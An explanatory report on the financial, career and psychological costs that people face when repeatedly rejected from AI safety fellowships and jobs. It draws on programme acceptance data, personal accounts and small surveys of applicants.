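# The personal costs of repeated rejection for people trying to enter AI safety work

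## How people apply for AI safety work and what a failed search can cost

AI safety work aims to reduce risks from advanced artificial intelligence through technical research, policy work, or the operations and communications jobs that support both. An AI safety role is a paid job, fellowship or grant with that stated purpose. Newcomers rarely start with a permanent job and usually take a series of short courses and fellowships first. These are fixed-term training or research placements that last from a few weeks to about six months, and most require a new application. Places are scarce, so most applications fail, and some people apply for months or years without getting in.

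Much of the field's recruitment and career advice grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that a small group of EA-aligned donors also funds many of the programmes that train researchers. Someone who applies to five programmes may therefore be applying to the same fairly small professional circle each time.

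### The usual route

A May 2026 guide on the forum LessWrong, *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, divides the technical route into four levels. The lowest level consists of introductory courses from BlueDot, a training organisation, which last about a week and are easy to get into. The second is skills training, above all ARENA, a month-long bootcamp in the engineering behind modern language models. People who don't get a place can work through the same material on their own.

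The third level is part-time, unpaid online research projects with a mentor, which people can do alongside a job. The aim is a first strong result, preferably a paper at a major machine-learning conference, and according to the guide this will probably take several projects in a row. The fourth level is full-time, paid, in-person fellowships, which are close to junior research jobs. Anecdotal evidence, according to the guide, suggests that people who get one typically already have a first-author paper at a top conference or something equivalent. Permanent jobs come next.

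The guide estimates that the whole transition takes several months if things go well and a year or more in the median case. This estimate is one author's judgement and seems to describe people who eventually enter the field.

Policy has its own, similar fellowships. Generalists, who want non-research work such as operations, communications or programme management, have fewer programmes to choose from. Contacts help in all of these areas. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that dealing with someone he already knew was "just so much easier".

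### One selection, from form to decision

GovAI, a research organisation in London, runs a three-month fellowship for people who want to do work other than research, such as policy engagement, events or fundraising. The timetable in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* shows roughly what one application involves. Written applications closed on 12 July 2026. Selected candidates then took an automated abstract reasoning test lasting about 20 minutes. In August, candidates completed a paid, remote work test, which is a sample task used in selection. A remote interview and reference checks followed in September, with final decisions due in October. The fellowship runs from 18 January to 9 April 2027 and pays £12,000. Candidates who reached the final stage therefore waited about three months for a decision, and successful candidates waited about three more to start work.

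Far more people go through MATS, a 12-week research fellowship in Berkeley and London that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened the forms and then scored applicants' materials against set criteria, and the 804 people who passed could then apply to particular mentors. Of these, 519 were invited to a work test or interview. Mentors ranked 189, and 126 got an offer.

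The other 63 people on those lists went on a waiting list. They are the clearest examples of near misses, meaning rejected applicants whom the selectors judged good enough but had no place for. Some may have got in later if others declined. A further 330 people were invited to a work test or interview but got no further.

### How many people get in

MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026, or 5.7% of applicants. A forum comment from inside the programme, *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, gives rates of 33% for summer 2022 and 4.3% for summer 2025, or about 7% for summer 2025 counting only people who completed every stage. The rate was roughly 15% around 2024. The steep fall therefore came before summer 2025, and the latest rate is if anything slightly higher than the previous summer's. MATS still turns away more people because the applicant pool has grown. MATS's *How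 has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort and 2,210 for the tenth, the summer 2026 cohort.

The AI company Anthropic's fellowship is even harder to enter. The *Roadmap* reports 32 participants from more than 2,000 applications for the fall 2025 cohort, so at most 1.6% of applications led to a place. Anthropic has since expanded the programme, and more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, so the current rate could be different. Future Impact Group, a fellowship that was fairly open to beginners in 2023, now accepts fewer than 2% of applicants, by an informal estimate.

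SPAR, a part-time online programme on the guide's third level, is the usual first try and a good deal easier. Applicants choose projects, and each project's mentor decides separately. SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives the fall 2025 results by how many projects a person applied to:

| Projects applied to | Share who got a place |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% |
| 3–5 | 20% |
| 6–10 | 33% |

People who apply to more projects evidently have better odds, but the improvement is smaller than it would be if each application had an independent chance of success. At the success rate of people who applied to one or two projects, six to ten independent applications would lead to a place about half the time, but two in three people who applied to six or more got no place. This is probably because applicants differ, so someone rejected by one mentor is more likely than average to be rejected by the next. The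 choice of project also matters, since the most popular one drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five.

Outsiders can't work out an acceptance rate for many other programmes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, announces up to 45 places in its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* but gives no number of applicants. Data on ordinary jobs is even patchier, though a single post can draw hundreds of applicants.

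### Why the rejections add up

At these rates it makes sense to apply widely. Someone looking for a technical placement in early 2027 could have applied to MATS by 6 September (MATS, *Frequently asked questions*), to the British programmes ERA by 13 September and LASR Labs by 20 September (Larkin, 2026, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*), and to the Anthropic fellowship by 18 October. These four deadlines fall within about six weeks, and most of the answers arrive close together in the autumn. Most programmes recruit once or twice a year, but MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, as it announced with its first autumn round, so one person can now be rejected by the same fellowship three times in twelve months.

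The blogger yeedrag recorded the hours spent applying to seven programmes in one such season, which came to about 60. MATS took 22 hours and did not make an offer. MATS tells applicants that the general form takes one or two hours, but yeedrag also applied to individual mentors and took a coding test and a work test. Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley, took about 17 hours and made an offer. ERA, which took three and a half hours, and SPAR also made offers. Yeedrag was a strong applicant having a good year and still received at least two rejections.

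MATS (2026) compared people's applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three cohorts, the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings. The coding test predicted who got in but barely predicted their mentors' ratings. The comparisons include only people who got in, which makes applications look less informative than they would be across the whole pool. Still, a single rejection is weak evidence about how well someone would have done.

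People who get into a fellowship still have to apply for whatever comes next. Fellows who want to stay at MATS for another 6 to 12 months need their mentor's endorsement and a new application. MATS reports that about 80% of those who apply succeed. Everyone else has to look for a job, a grant or another fellowship. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of 647 alumni of several programmes, found that 21.5% had done more than one.

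### Four kinds of cost

People whose search fails have spent time applying and must also deal with being rejected. Successful applicants spend that time too. For example, yeedrag spent 60 hours on a search that ended in three offers. A shorter application form would save time for both groups, but it would do little for someone who has just lost their best chance of the year.

The financial cost is the easiest to see. People who keep their job and apply in the evenings mostly lose time, while people who quit live on their savings. Their runway is how long those savings last without income from a job, and their burn rate is what a year of searching costs them in spent savings and forgone pay. Suppose an applicant leaves a job in July 2026 with £20,000 and spends £2,000 a month, which gives them ten months of runway. Waiting for GovAI's October decision uses up three of those months whatever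 the answer is, so that spending is a cost of searching. If rejected, they also miss out on the £12,000 salary and face another round. The next GovAI deadline that Larkin lists, 22 November, is for fellowships in summer 2027, after their savings run out in May.

Career capital means the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that improve a person's later job prospects. A software engineer who spends a year on safety courses and unpaid projects misses a year of promotions and recent experience in their old line of work, though some of what they learned will be useful there too. That loss comes from the search itself, but a rejected applicant also misses the mentor, the reference and perhaps the paper that the placement would have provided, which can make their next application weaker. MATS found that, among the kinds of reference applicants offered, those from AI safety organisations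 had the strongest link with selection, and an applicant whom no such organisation has taken on will struggle to get one.

The psychological strain also starts before any decision arrives. An applicant with four pending applications spends weeks not knowing which city they will live in by January, or whether to accept other work. Rejection brings disappointment and often self-doubt, and clumsy handling makes it worse. According to yeedrag, CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, accidentally told every applicant that they had reached the second stage. An hour later it rejected those who had not, and a week later it rejected them again, and some of them were pretty upset. MARS, a mentoring programme, sent a rejection email in which each recipient could see everyone else rejected in that round.

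Finally, people can lose trust in the field or its institutions, even without being rejected. In a comment on the *Roadmap*, one prospective applicant described looking into a listed provider and finding that it also sold a research programme for about $3,000. The founder replied that the listed safety fellowship was separate and free. By then the commenter, who had not yet applied, doubted the provider, its funder and the rest of the list. People who lose trust because of a rejection tend to question the field's sincerity. MATS calls AI risk one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges, and someone who has read that and then joined the 94% without an offer may wonder whether the claim is sincere.

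### Who keeps count

Nobody can say how large these costs are overall, because there is no public census of applicants. Programmes follow the people they accept. Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows joined the company full-time, and *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers only alumni. Since 2024, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours has collected career information from people interested in AI risk, but it does not appear to have published how many have stable jobs, live on short-term funding or are still looking.

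MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 567 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, said they had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Applying again may improve people's chances, but the data don't prove it, for two reasons. First, the form asks only for a yes or no, so MATS cannot tell from it who narrowly missed out last time and who was rejected at the first stage. Second, the analysis notes that people whose record has not improved may not reapply, and the comparison leaves out anyone who gave up because they ran out of money, lost heart or found something better to do. The analysis recommends that MATS start recording which cohort returning applicants came from and how far they got, which would fix the first problem but not the second.

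## First-person accounts of long searches

Most available information about rejected applicants comes from those who chose to write about their experience, usually on LessWrong or the EA Forum. Of eight people who described searches between 2016 and 2026, five mainly wanted AI safety work. Two applied for EA jobs in general, which range from grantmaking to animal welfare, and one applied in AI safety and several other fields.

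The EA job searches are still relevant because EA's employers, donors and career advice overlap a good deal with those in AI safety. The jobs that one EA applicant missed out on at the last stage included a project manager post for GovAI.

### Three people who stopped

The most widely read account is *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, from 2019. Its pseudonymous writer had an excellent academic record and several published papers, but had applied for 20 EA positions in twelve months without getting an offer. The jobs were in research on the long-term future, grantmaking and building the EA movement, and only a few involved AI. The account lists the stage reached in each application and the hours spent on it. The writer withdrew from three, one employer decided to hire nobody, and another never replied.

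The hours add up to about 300, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work. The writer guessed that finding vacancies, choosing between them and researching visas would roughly double this. Early rejections took two or three hours each. Five applications took almost 60% of the time: a research fellowship in Oxford (50 hours, of which 30 went on a research proposal), a biosecurity grant (40), two jobs that ended with work trials (32 each), and a research post at Open Philanthropy, a large EA-aligned funder (22). Five applications seem to have failed at the last stage, where the usual feedback was that the applicant was good enough but somebody else was better. A strong applicant can therefore lose much more time to a failed application than a weak one, who is rejected after an hour or two. The writer eventually moved on to other EA work.

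Richard Möhn, a programmer with a bachelor's degree in computer science, spent four years from April 2016 trying to become an alignment researcher, someone who works on making AI systems do what people intend. He wanted to stay in southern Japan for family reasons, so he needed a grant or a remote employer. He spent much of the first year trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organisation, and a single application could take him up to a week. From 2017 he lived on part-time work. Then Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. When that money ended, Möhn applied to two EA grant funds, and both turned him down. AI Safety Camp, a research programme, accepted him for its 2020 camp in Toronto, but he couldn't find the money to live on while it ran.

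Möhn blamed only himself. He thought his biggest strategic mistake had been chasing results and jobs from the beginning, because studying machine-learning basics for two years first would have made him much quicker later. He afterwards softened this, and thought projects might have been fine if he had stuck to one area. He had also constantly doubted whether his research was useful, whereas he could tell when software worked. He went back to software engineering, and wrote that after four years of doing what he should do, he would now try doing what was fun. He still kept ties to the field, and from October 2020 he coordinated applications for a later AI Safety Camp.

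A former software developer in Canada made a more deliberate career change. By early 2023, after about five years of full-time programming, the developer was burnt out and worried about AI. Machine-learning researchers and policymakers seemed to be talking past each other, and the developer saw an obvious need for someone who understood both. The developer took a policy-oriented master's degree, funded by scholarships, wrote a thesis on how states could prepare for AI crises, did a government internship and graduated in October 2025. The developer then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to every organisation that had vacancies and was affiliated with the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks. None of these applications led to an interview.

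In 2026, a year after the internship ended, the developer gave up. The explanations given were fairly ordinary. There were few such jobs in Canada, and the developer had hardly any direct policy experience. One application form asked for the most impactful area of AI governance the applicant had worked on, and the developer had no good answer.

### Two people who got in

Jim Chapman, an urban planning consultant with 30 years of experience, was 57 and could have retired in about a year when he decided to move into work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He cared mostly about AI. His account (Chapman, 2025) is unusually useful because he logged his time and published the log before he knew how his search would turn out.

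From late 2023 to December 2024 he spent about 740 hours on the attempt. Applying for 21 jobs took about 80 hours, or 11% of the total. He spent roughly two-thirds of the time learning and meeting people, through courses, career coaching, four conferences, a hundred or so podcasts and 136 one-to-one conversations. The rest went to short contracts and an incubator for new AI safety organisations. For several months he assumed that his past experience was irrelevant to such a different subject, and he did not start looking at operations jobs, which used skills he already had, until around April 2024. All 21 applications failed, and he was still looking when he published the diary in March 2025.

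Chapman applied for 27 more jobs in the first four months of 2025, which brought him to about 50 rejections. On 3 June 2025 he became operations director of MATS. He noticed afterwards that he already had the core skills he offered MATS before he began his search. The search added knowledge of the field and people who could vouch for him. Three of the references he gave MATS came from it, one from contract work for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an organisation that supports the EA movement, and two from the incubator. He had also spent six months as the unpaid, part-time chief operating officer of a research group he met at the incubator. Such references seem to matter for staff jobs at MATS as well as for its fellowship.

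Emily Marais, a freelance web designer and developer, described treating paid work like a side project for six months in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026). In that time she redesigned the events page of one AI safety organisation and the entire website of another, both for free. She also took courses, rebuilt her portfolio and went to a large EA conference in London. By 9 June 2026 she had some promising leads but no contract.

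Her first offer of paid work arrived just after she posted this. A week later, in *Plugging the generalist gap in AI safety with freelancers* (2026), she explained that she would probably still have no offer if she had wanted a full-time job, because an organisation risks much less on a couple of days of freelance work. That seems right, but it also means that her first contract isn't really comparable to the career Chapman got.

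### Two people in the middle

Nathan Helm-Burger left a career in data science and by November 2024 had been getting rejections for more than three years. Another writer left a 20-year career in aviation in September 2025 without a plan, because she felt she could no longer stay. She has since applied for jobs, training programmes, career advice and incubators in AI safety, animal welfare, global health and other areas, so only some of her rejections relate to AI safety.

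She got occasional positive signals and a steady stream of refusals that gave her little idea why she had been turned down. In 2026 she published a checklist of possible explanations: she might lack expertise, network badly or be choosing the wrong openings, employers might find her background hard to interpret, or the competition might be very strong. She couldn't tell which were true. She also wrote that she needed access to programmes and contacts to become a stronger candidate, but had to be a stronger candidate to get that access.

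### Money and career capital

Hardly anyone estimated what the search cost them. Möhn came closest, reporting that he needed about $5,000 a month as a freelance researcher to cover rent, food, social insurance and periods without funding. At that rate, someone would spend $60,000 in a year without income.

Most of these people had some financial security. Chapman kept his job, with a reduced workload, and had no deadline. The Canadian developer had scholarships for the degree. The 2019 applicant had enough runway that money wasn't crucial, and at first forgot to mention that employers had paid for some tests and trials in 4 of the 20 processes. A commenter on *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, who eventually got an EA research post, spent at least 220 hours on changing career in 2018. They also flew from Germany to San Francisco for a conference, which cost between 10% and 50% of their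 available savings. They said they could invest that much only because they had savings and could always move back in with well-off parents.

After losing her job at an animal advocacy organisation, a fundraiser in Austria applied for 22 EA roles, which she lists in *dispatches from the job hunt*. Nine led to an interview or a work test. Her only offer was informal and paid barely more than the minimum wage, which she couldn't accept with a mortgage and two dependents. Her search covered EA jobs in general, but anyone with a family could face the same problem when applying to small AI safety non-profits.

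Paid work tests help a bit. Employers paid Chapman $2,050 for about 36 hours of them, or $57 an hour, which is a decent rate but covers a small part of a search that took well over 740 hours. But another commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that someone who accepts a two-week trial may have to quit their current job to do it, and that employers used to applicants with savings may not think of this.

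The effect on career capital depended heavily on whether people had left their old work. Chapman and Marais both continued theirs. Chapman gained references, and Marais gained two portfolio pieces, though she presumably lost some commercial income. Möhn studied machine-learning basics three times and expected to forget them again, but he still got a software job during the pandemic with his older skills.

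The Canadian developer is probably worse off. Their programming experience has been going out of date since 2023, and their newer policy knowledge now is too, because the field moves fast and a year of silence from employers made it hard to keep reading the literature. People who retrain can therefore end up with two sets of increasingly outdated skills, and this developer never got to use the second set in a permanent job.

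### Strain and trust

The 2019 applicant found repeated rejection mentally hard and described "a feeling of being a total loser" who would never contribute anything. One person who replied had made more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months, and their depression and anxiety had become more severe. EA had been the biggest thing in their life for years, and well-informed friends had fully expected them to get an EA job. Another said that trying to break into professional EA had left them severely depressed for a year and a half, and that no other work situation had made them nearly as miserable.

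These comments were about EA jobs in general, and both people may have been vulnerable for other reasons. The first described an existing illness getting worse. But both described being harmed in the same way, by building their identity and friendships around a movement whose employers then rejected them. An accountant rejected by a firm doesn't usually lose a social circle and a sense of purpose as well.

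Even the commenter who got the research post wrote that an excessive focus on EA jobs had harmed their well-being, and that seeing impressive friends fail had made the commenter feel more pressure to perform. They had also become more reluctant to introduce new people to EA, for fear of setting them up for the same frustration.

Chapman was disappointed by each rejection but says he never hesitated to apply again. He did have serious doubts about the whole plan in November 2024. The aviation professional wrote of loneliness, doubt and fear. The Canadian developer had reached "a personal breaking point" after a year of waiting, and thought that even if persisting was a good idea, they no longer had the energy to do it.

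Yet the developer didn't expect to regret the attempt. Programming had felt merely adequate, while the master's degree had been a reminder of what it was like to be good at something. The developer also reasoned that if some people are to help with AI, many need to try and fail. Möhn sounded relieved. He had spent years on work that made him doubt himself, and stopping let him go back to work he enjoyed. An abandoned search isn't always a pure loss, since the developer's had been an escape from programming and Möhn's had become something he was glad to leave.

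The 2019 accounts show the loss of trust most clearly. The applicant felt that the message from EA was "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people", but admitted that nobody had literally said this. The commenter with depression gradually stopped identifying with EA and became disillusioned about contributing to work on the long-term future.

Möhn, by contrast, said that people had treated him well, and thanked them. Once Chapman had the job, he gave $1,000 to each organisation that had helped him and could take donations from individuals. Marais stayed hopeful but had heard "whispers of exploitation", since newcomers have to work for free to get paid work and are expected to be willing to sacrifice for the cause. She didn't report being exploited herself.

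I would expect expectations to explain some of this, but that is a guess from a handful of cases.

After reading most of the available careers advice, going to several conferences and talking to dozens of people, the 2019 applicant believed that EA organisations were badly short of talent and that a job would be easy to get. The applicant later called this belief crucial to how the year went. Chapman learned early that hundreds of people wanted the same jobs, and he took rejection less personally.

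### Warm words and no reasons

Insiders encouraged almost all of these people, but their results fell short of that encouragement. Staff at EA organisations, some of them senior, were surprised to hear that other organisations had rejected the 2019 applicant. More than one person had seriously suggested that the applicant try for the job of chief operating officer at Open Philanthropy, which went to the person who had run operations for Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Personal invitations to apply were also easy to misread. A friend of the applicant announced a job offer, or something "really close" to one, which turned out to be a well-written invitation that probably went to quite a few people. An Open Philanthropy recruiter replied that the organisation's invitations were only lightly personalised, and that its hiring committee would discuss the problem.

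The same thing happened years later in AI safety. PhD students and government officials told the Canadian developer "wow, you sound super-qualified". Two career advice services and people at the London conference told Marais that the field needed her skills. People at conferences also told Chapman that the field needed someone with his experience, and he did get a job, about a year after his first conference. So the encouragement is sometimes right, but it doesn't help much in predicting who will get a job.

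Denis, a commenter on Marais's post, plausibly suggested that people who work at EA organisations sincerely believe getting hired is a matter of time because they mostly know colleagues who also got in. Among the applicants they know, the success rate is 100%. A simpler reason is probably that someone who chats with a capable applicant at a conference doesn't see the 300 others a hiring manager is considering.

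Employers see the whole applicant pool, but they rarely explained their decisions. The 2019 applicant usually got feedback only after reaching the final stage, and it was different every time. The developer never got far enough to receive any. The fundraiser eventually asked strangers on the internet to point out her blind spot. Chapman got one thoughtful rejection, from a journalism fellowship hiring an operations manager. The fellowship described what successful candidates had in common, such as three or more years of managing projects, but had too many applicants to comment on his application.

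Three employers told Chapman how many people had applied: 372, 130 and 170. He found the numbers disheartening, but they are more informative than most feedback. In the pool of 170, he was one of about 20 people who reached the work test, which put him in roughly the top eighth.

Without such information, people find it hard to decide when to stop, and they put off other decisions in the meantime. The developer wrote that a year is a long time to put your life on hold. The aviation professional called her situation a "psychological holding pattern". The 2019 applicant thought that they would have chosen applications more carefully and explored other careers sooner if they had known the odds.

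### Seven hundred rejections

Some people persist for much longer and succeed. BlueDot Impact's podcast episode *Quitting OpenAI When Everyone Else Wanted In* features Ashyana-Jasmine Kachra, an AI ethics and safety manager at Google DeepMind who started with a politics degree and received 700 job rejections. Kachra also tested GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour at OpenAI and chose to leave. BlueDot presents the story as an example of what relentless persistence can lead to.

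It's unclear how many of Kachra's 700 rejections were for AI safety jobs. The applications can't have been much like those of the 2019 applicant, who spent about 15 hours on each. At that rate, 700 applications would take 10,500 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, so Kachra's were probably much quicker on average. *Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?* puts the typical number of applications needed to get a job at 100 to 200 or more across the whole labour market, so 700 is extreme but fits a general job search. Someone who has failed at 20 long, specialised applications can't learn much about their own chances from Kachra's search.

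The larger problem is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions only from the cases that succeeded. Suppose 100 equally able people each make 50 applications, and every application has an independent 1% chance of success. About 40 of them will get a job and 60 won't. Podcast hosts will interview some of the 40, who can all truthfully say that they kept going and it worked, but the other 60 kept going just as long. Listeners who hear only from the first group will overestimate how much persistence helps.

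This applies to Chapman too. After MATS hired him, he looked back over his search and picked out the steps that had led there, which form a neat chain from a conference to an incubator to a job. The diary from three months earlier describes many of the same steps, but at that point they had led to 21 rejections and the outcome was still unknown. The aviation professional made the same point about other people's careers, which hindsight makes look more direct than they were. This was one of her reasons for writing before she knew how her own search would end. Marais also wrote before her first offer, though only just before. Accounts like these are more trustworthy than success stories in one important respect, because the outcome couldn't influence what the writer included.

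These accounts come only from people who decided to write, which probably biases them in more than one direction. A commenter on the 2019 post thought that "the one who writes the post about it is likely to be the outlier". The applicant agreed that 20 applications was unusual, but had received several private messages from people with similar experiences, and knew several other strong candidates who had applied for at least five EA positions and got none. Readers who reply to a post about rejection are also more likely to have a bad experience to share, so the thread can't be used to estimate how common severe depression is among applicants.

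Other people have good reasons not to publish their own accounts. The 2019 applicant used a pseudonym to hide the post from future employers, and took down a linked CV when the post spread further than expected. The commenter who got the research job was nervous about sharing their numbers even after being hired. Someone still applying to the same few dozen organisations has more to lose by publishing a list of failures.

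People who gave up after two or three rejections and found a good job elsewhere have little reason to write a post, and their absence makes the typical search look worse than it is. People who ran out of money are also missing, which makes the typical search look better than it is. Another career changer mentions one of them in a comment under Marais's post, saying that her mentor is leaving the field because of family obligations and the need for an income.

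## Interview studies and surveys of applicants and workers

Interviews and surveys reach a somewhat wider group than forum posts do, because some people who would never publish an account of their search will talk to an interviewer or fill in an anonymous form. But the existing studies are small, and community members who are not trained researchers ran several of them, recruiting participants through the community's own channels.

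### Experienced professionals

In 2026 a small team with direct experience of trying to enter AI safety interviewed 25 people. Eighteen were established professionals seriously trying to move into the field, and the other seven led organisations or worked on recruiting for them. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in areas such as technology, law, government and healthcare. Thirteen people described the move as the most complicated career change they had attempted.

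Most of those trying to move into the field had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications, conferences and mentoring programmes, so the 740 hours Chapman logged may be fairly normal for someone with a long career behind them. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while responsible for a family. Three had won a career transition grant or a paid fellowship. Three said they could afford the attempt but knew others who couldn't.

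Seven of the 18 interviewees no longer felt able to keep investing in the move. It's unclear how many of the seven gave up, because the interviewers didn't separate people who had already got in from people who were still trying. The sample also probably overrepresents frustrated applicants. Most of the 18 came forward after the team published an article about how hard it is for generalists to enter the field, and someone who had found a job within a month had little reason to reply. The counts are good evidence that these things happen to experienced people, but not of how often they happen.

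One senior professional went through an eight-stage selection process over eight months for a job managing a small team. It included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial, more than the candidate would have faced for a higher-level job in another industry. How much a candidate loses in such a process depends mostly on whether they have an income in the meantime. Someone spending £2,000 a month from savings would use up £16,000 before hearing the result, while someone who had kept their old job would lose perhaps a few days of work.

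Another candidate reached the final interview after weeks of applications and work tests, only to find that the interviewer didn't know what the candidate had already submitted. Five people said that application forms take much longer than employers estimate. One had come across forms that employers estimated would take half an hour but that contained several essay questions.

Employers also struggle with the volume of applications. One organisation received 670 for a single post in special projects. Estimates of how long employers spend on each candidate ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes. At those rates, one person would need about six to 56 hours to read all 670.

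The interviewers roughly estimated how much time applicants spend on one vacancy. If 500 people each spend four hours applying, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and the person who gets the job accounts for only four of them. Even if 90% of the applications were AI-written and took almost no effort, the other 50 people would still have spent 200 hours. These inputs are made up, but they help explain how the field can waste so much time on one vacancy while each applicant loses only an afternoon. The harm to an individual comes from applying dozens of times.

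The evidence is mixed on whether employers are rejecting people they should hire. One hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified to go further, which suggests that many applicants narrowly miss out. But another organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs were "surprisingly underperformant" in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. A recruiter had also met applicants who couldn't talk about the experience listed on their CVs. An experienced professional who gets a form rejection can't tell whether they narrowly missed out or the employer doubted that their experience was real.

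Nine of the professionals didn't know which qualities or credentials employers were looking for, which seems to be partly the employers' fault. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested whether candidates knew the community, such as which events they had attended, which programmes they had joined, or whether they used the right vocabulary. One applicant with ten years of experience in product management was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what sort of project would count. A public health specialist with more than 20 years of experience, who commented on the published interviews, had heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety.

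Rejection can affect experienced applicants' career capital in ways that younger applicants' accounts don't show. A 25-year-old who fails to get in loses a year or two of progress, while someone with 20 years of experience may find that the field gives them little credit for it. If they have left their job, they have also stopped building on that experience where it counted. This seems odd given the same team's earlier interviews with staff at AI safety organisations, several of whom thought the field lacked experienced people in particular. They also said that the most reliable way in for generalists was to know someone.

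One interviewee said of entering the field that "there are gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Another held back criticism of an organisation's hiring because the organisation also acted as a reference. If such reluctance is common, employers hear less about the burden their hiring places on applicants than they would in a larger industry, where an annoyed candidate can complain and apply elsewhere.

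Five of the 18 were building their own projects, such as consultancies or new organisations, and three were considering it. Some people found they could start contributing once they stepped back from applications and put their energy into independent projects and conversations, though it is unclear where their income will come from.

### Job seekers across effective altruism

In an earlier, larger study, a job seeker who had applied unsuccessfully for 17 roles at EA organisations surveyed 91 other job seekers in August and September 2023. She found them through EA chat groups, a careers group on LinkedIn and the online community of a career advice service, and then interviewed 19 of them for about 15 minutes each. Participants wanted to work on AI safety, animal welfare, climate change, global health or other causes, so this is evidence about the wider EA job market. Nearly half of the 91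 were in the first ten years of their careers, and another sixth had just graduated.

She asked how they felt about their search. Of the 84 who answered, 75 (89%) expressed negative feelings such as stress, frustration or hopelessness, and five expressed positive ones. If the seven who skipped the question all felt fine, the negative share would still be 82% of the whole sample.

The researcher had no comparison group for these numbers, and she pointed out that looking for a job is unpleasant almost everywhere. A survey of current job seekers also overrepresents long searches, because someone who searches for three years is much more likely to be looking while the survey is open than someone who finds work in two weeks. Still, the interviewees had been searching for four months on average, with a range from one month to three years, so it doesn't seem to take years of rejection for people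 to feel bad about a search.

The survey also asked what was stopping people from finding the right job. The most common answers were having to switch fields (19 mentions), low confidence or other psychological difficulties (15) and competition (13). Age came up 11 times, as did immigration problems or perceived discrimination by country. Only four people mentioned salary requirements.

Money came up much more in the interviews than in the survey. Several people were running out of savings. One had not had a full-time job for years and said that at this point they just needed money. Another had no reliable computer or internet connection at home and could apply for jobs only from work, on their employer's equipment. When asked what would help most, several people laughed and said "a job". The survey probably missed this because its question was about causes, and running out of money is a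 result of not finding work.

Most interviewees complained that hiring was opaque, even when the employer had published every step. The researcher thought they meant that they could see the stages but not how employers made their decisions. People who asked for feedback and got it learned little because employers mostly offered praise, and they still couldn't tell whether the same weakness had led to every rejection or a different one each time. Job seekers who got no reply or a standard email tended to feel slightly hostile to the employer, while those who got any personal reply were grateful even when it wasn't useful.

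A few people had begun to doubt that the jobs existed, after seeing employers receive hundreds of applications and then advertise the same post again. The researcher, who had done a lot of hiring herself, thought there were more ordinary explanations, such as a low salary, overly specific requirements or a new employee who hadn't worked out. She is probably right, but applicants can't see these reasons, so it's understandable that they come to distrust the process. Many had also sought career counselling from a leading advice service and been turned down.

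The study has the usual weaknesses of a one-person project. The researcher took notes by hand instead of recording the interviews, and everyone she interviewed had volunteered. She chose not to ask about gender, ethnicity or nationality, and later called this a mistake because she couldn't compare groups.

### Australia and New Zealand

The only survey specifically about AI safety careers that includes many people trying to enter them comes from Australia and New Zealand. A community organiser there interviewed 35 people interested in technical or governance work for about an hour each. The organiser turned the problems they described into a list of 15 possible barriers, added two questions about mental health, and surveyed 37 people on all 17 items. Twenty of them wanted an AI safety role and 17 already had one. Twenty-one were doing or seeking technical work, 13 governance and policy work,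 and three movement building.

Respondents rated each barrier from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). These are some of the average scores:

| Barrier | Everyone (37) | Governance (13) | Technical (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few well-paid local jobs | 3.11 | 3.46 | 2.81 |
| Lack of mentorship | 3.03 | 2.62 | 3.30 |
| Confusion about how much to learn | 2.72 | 3.08 | 2.55 |
| Financial limitations | 2.24 | 2.92 | 1.90 |
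| Lack of good feedback on their work | 2.08 | 1.23 | 2.50 |

Jobs and mentorship were the two biggest barriers overall, but a score of 3 means only "moderately", and no barrier averaged close to "very". Access to career advice was near the bottom, at 1.75, so people in the region seem to have found advice more easily than work.

Governance respondents were moderately limited by money, and technical respondents a little less than "somewhat" limited, a gap of about one point. One likely reason is that governance respondents also reported a worse shortage of local jobs. Paid technical fellowships and remote research may also help technical respondents, though the organiser didn't ask about this.

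The published results don't show how much individual answers varied, so it's hard to judge how seriously to take a one-point gap. If answers typically fell about 1.5 points from the average, the difference between groups of 13 and 21 would have a standard error of roughly 0.5, and a gap of this size would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The organiser compared the groups on 15 barriers, so one such gap would not be very surprising even if the two groups were really the same. The finding is plausible but needs to be tested in a larger sample.

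Thirty-six people reported how often they had felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI safety career. Two answered "always", 12 "often", 12 "sometimes", seven "rarely" and three "never". This means 39% felt lonely often or always, and 72% at least sometimes. An automatic summary on the EA Forum puts the share at two thirds, but it counts only "often" and "sometimes", omitting the two people who answered "always".

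The published percentages for technical respondents also contain a small mistake. They are calculated out of all 21 respondents, although only 20 answered, so they add up to about 95%. With the correct total, 35% of technical respondents were lonely often or always, nearly the same as the 38% of governance respondents.

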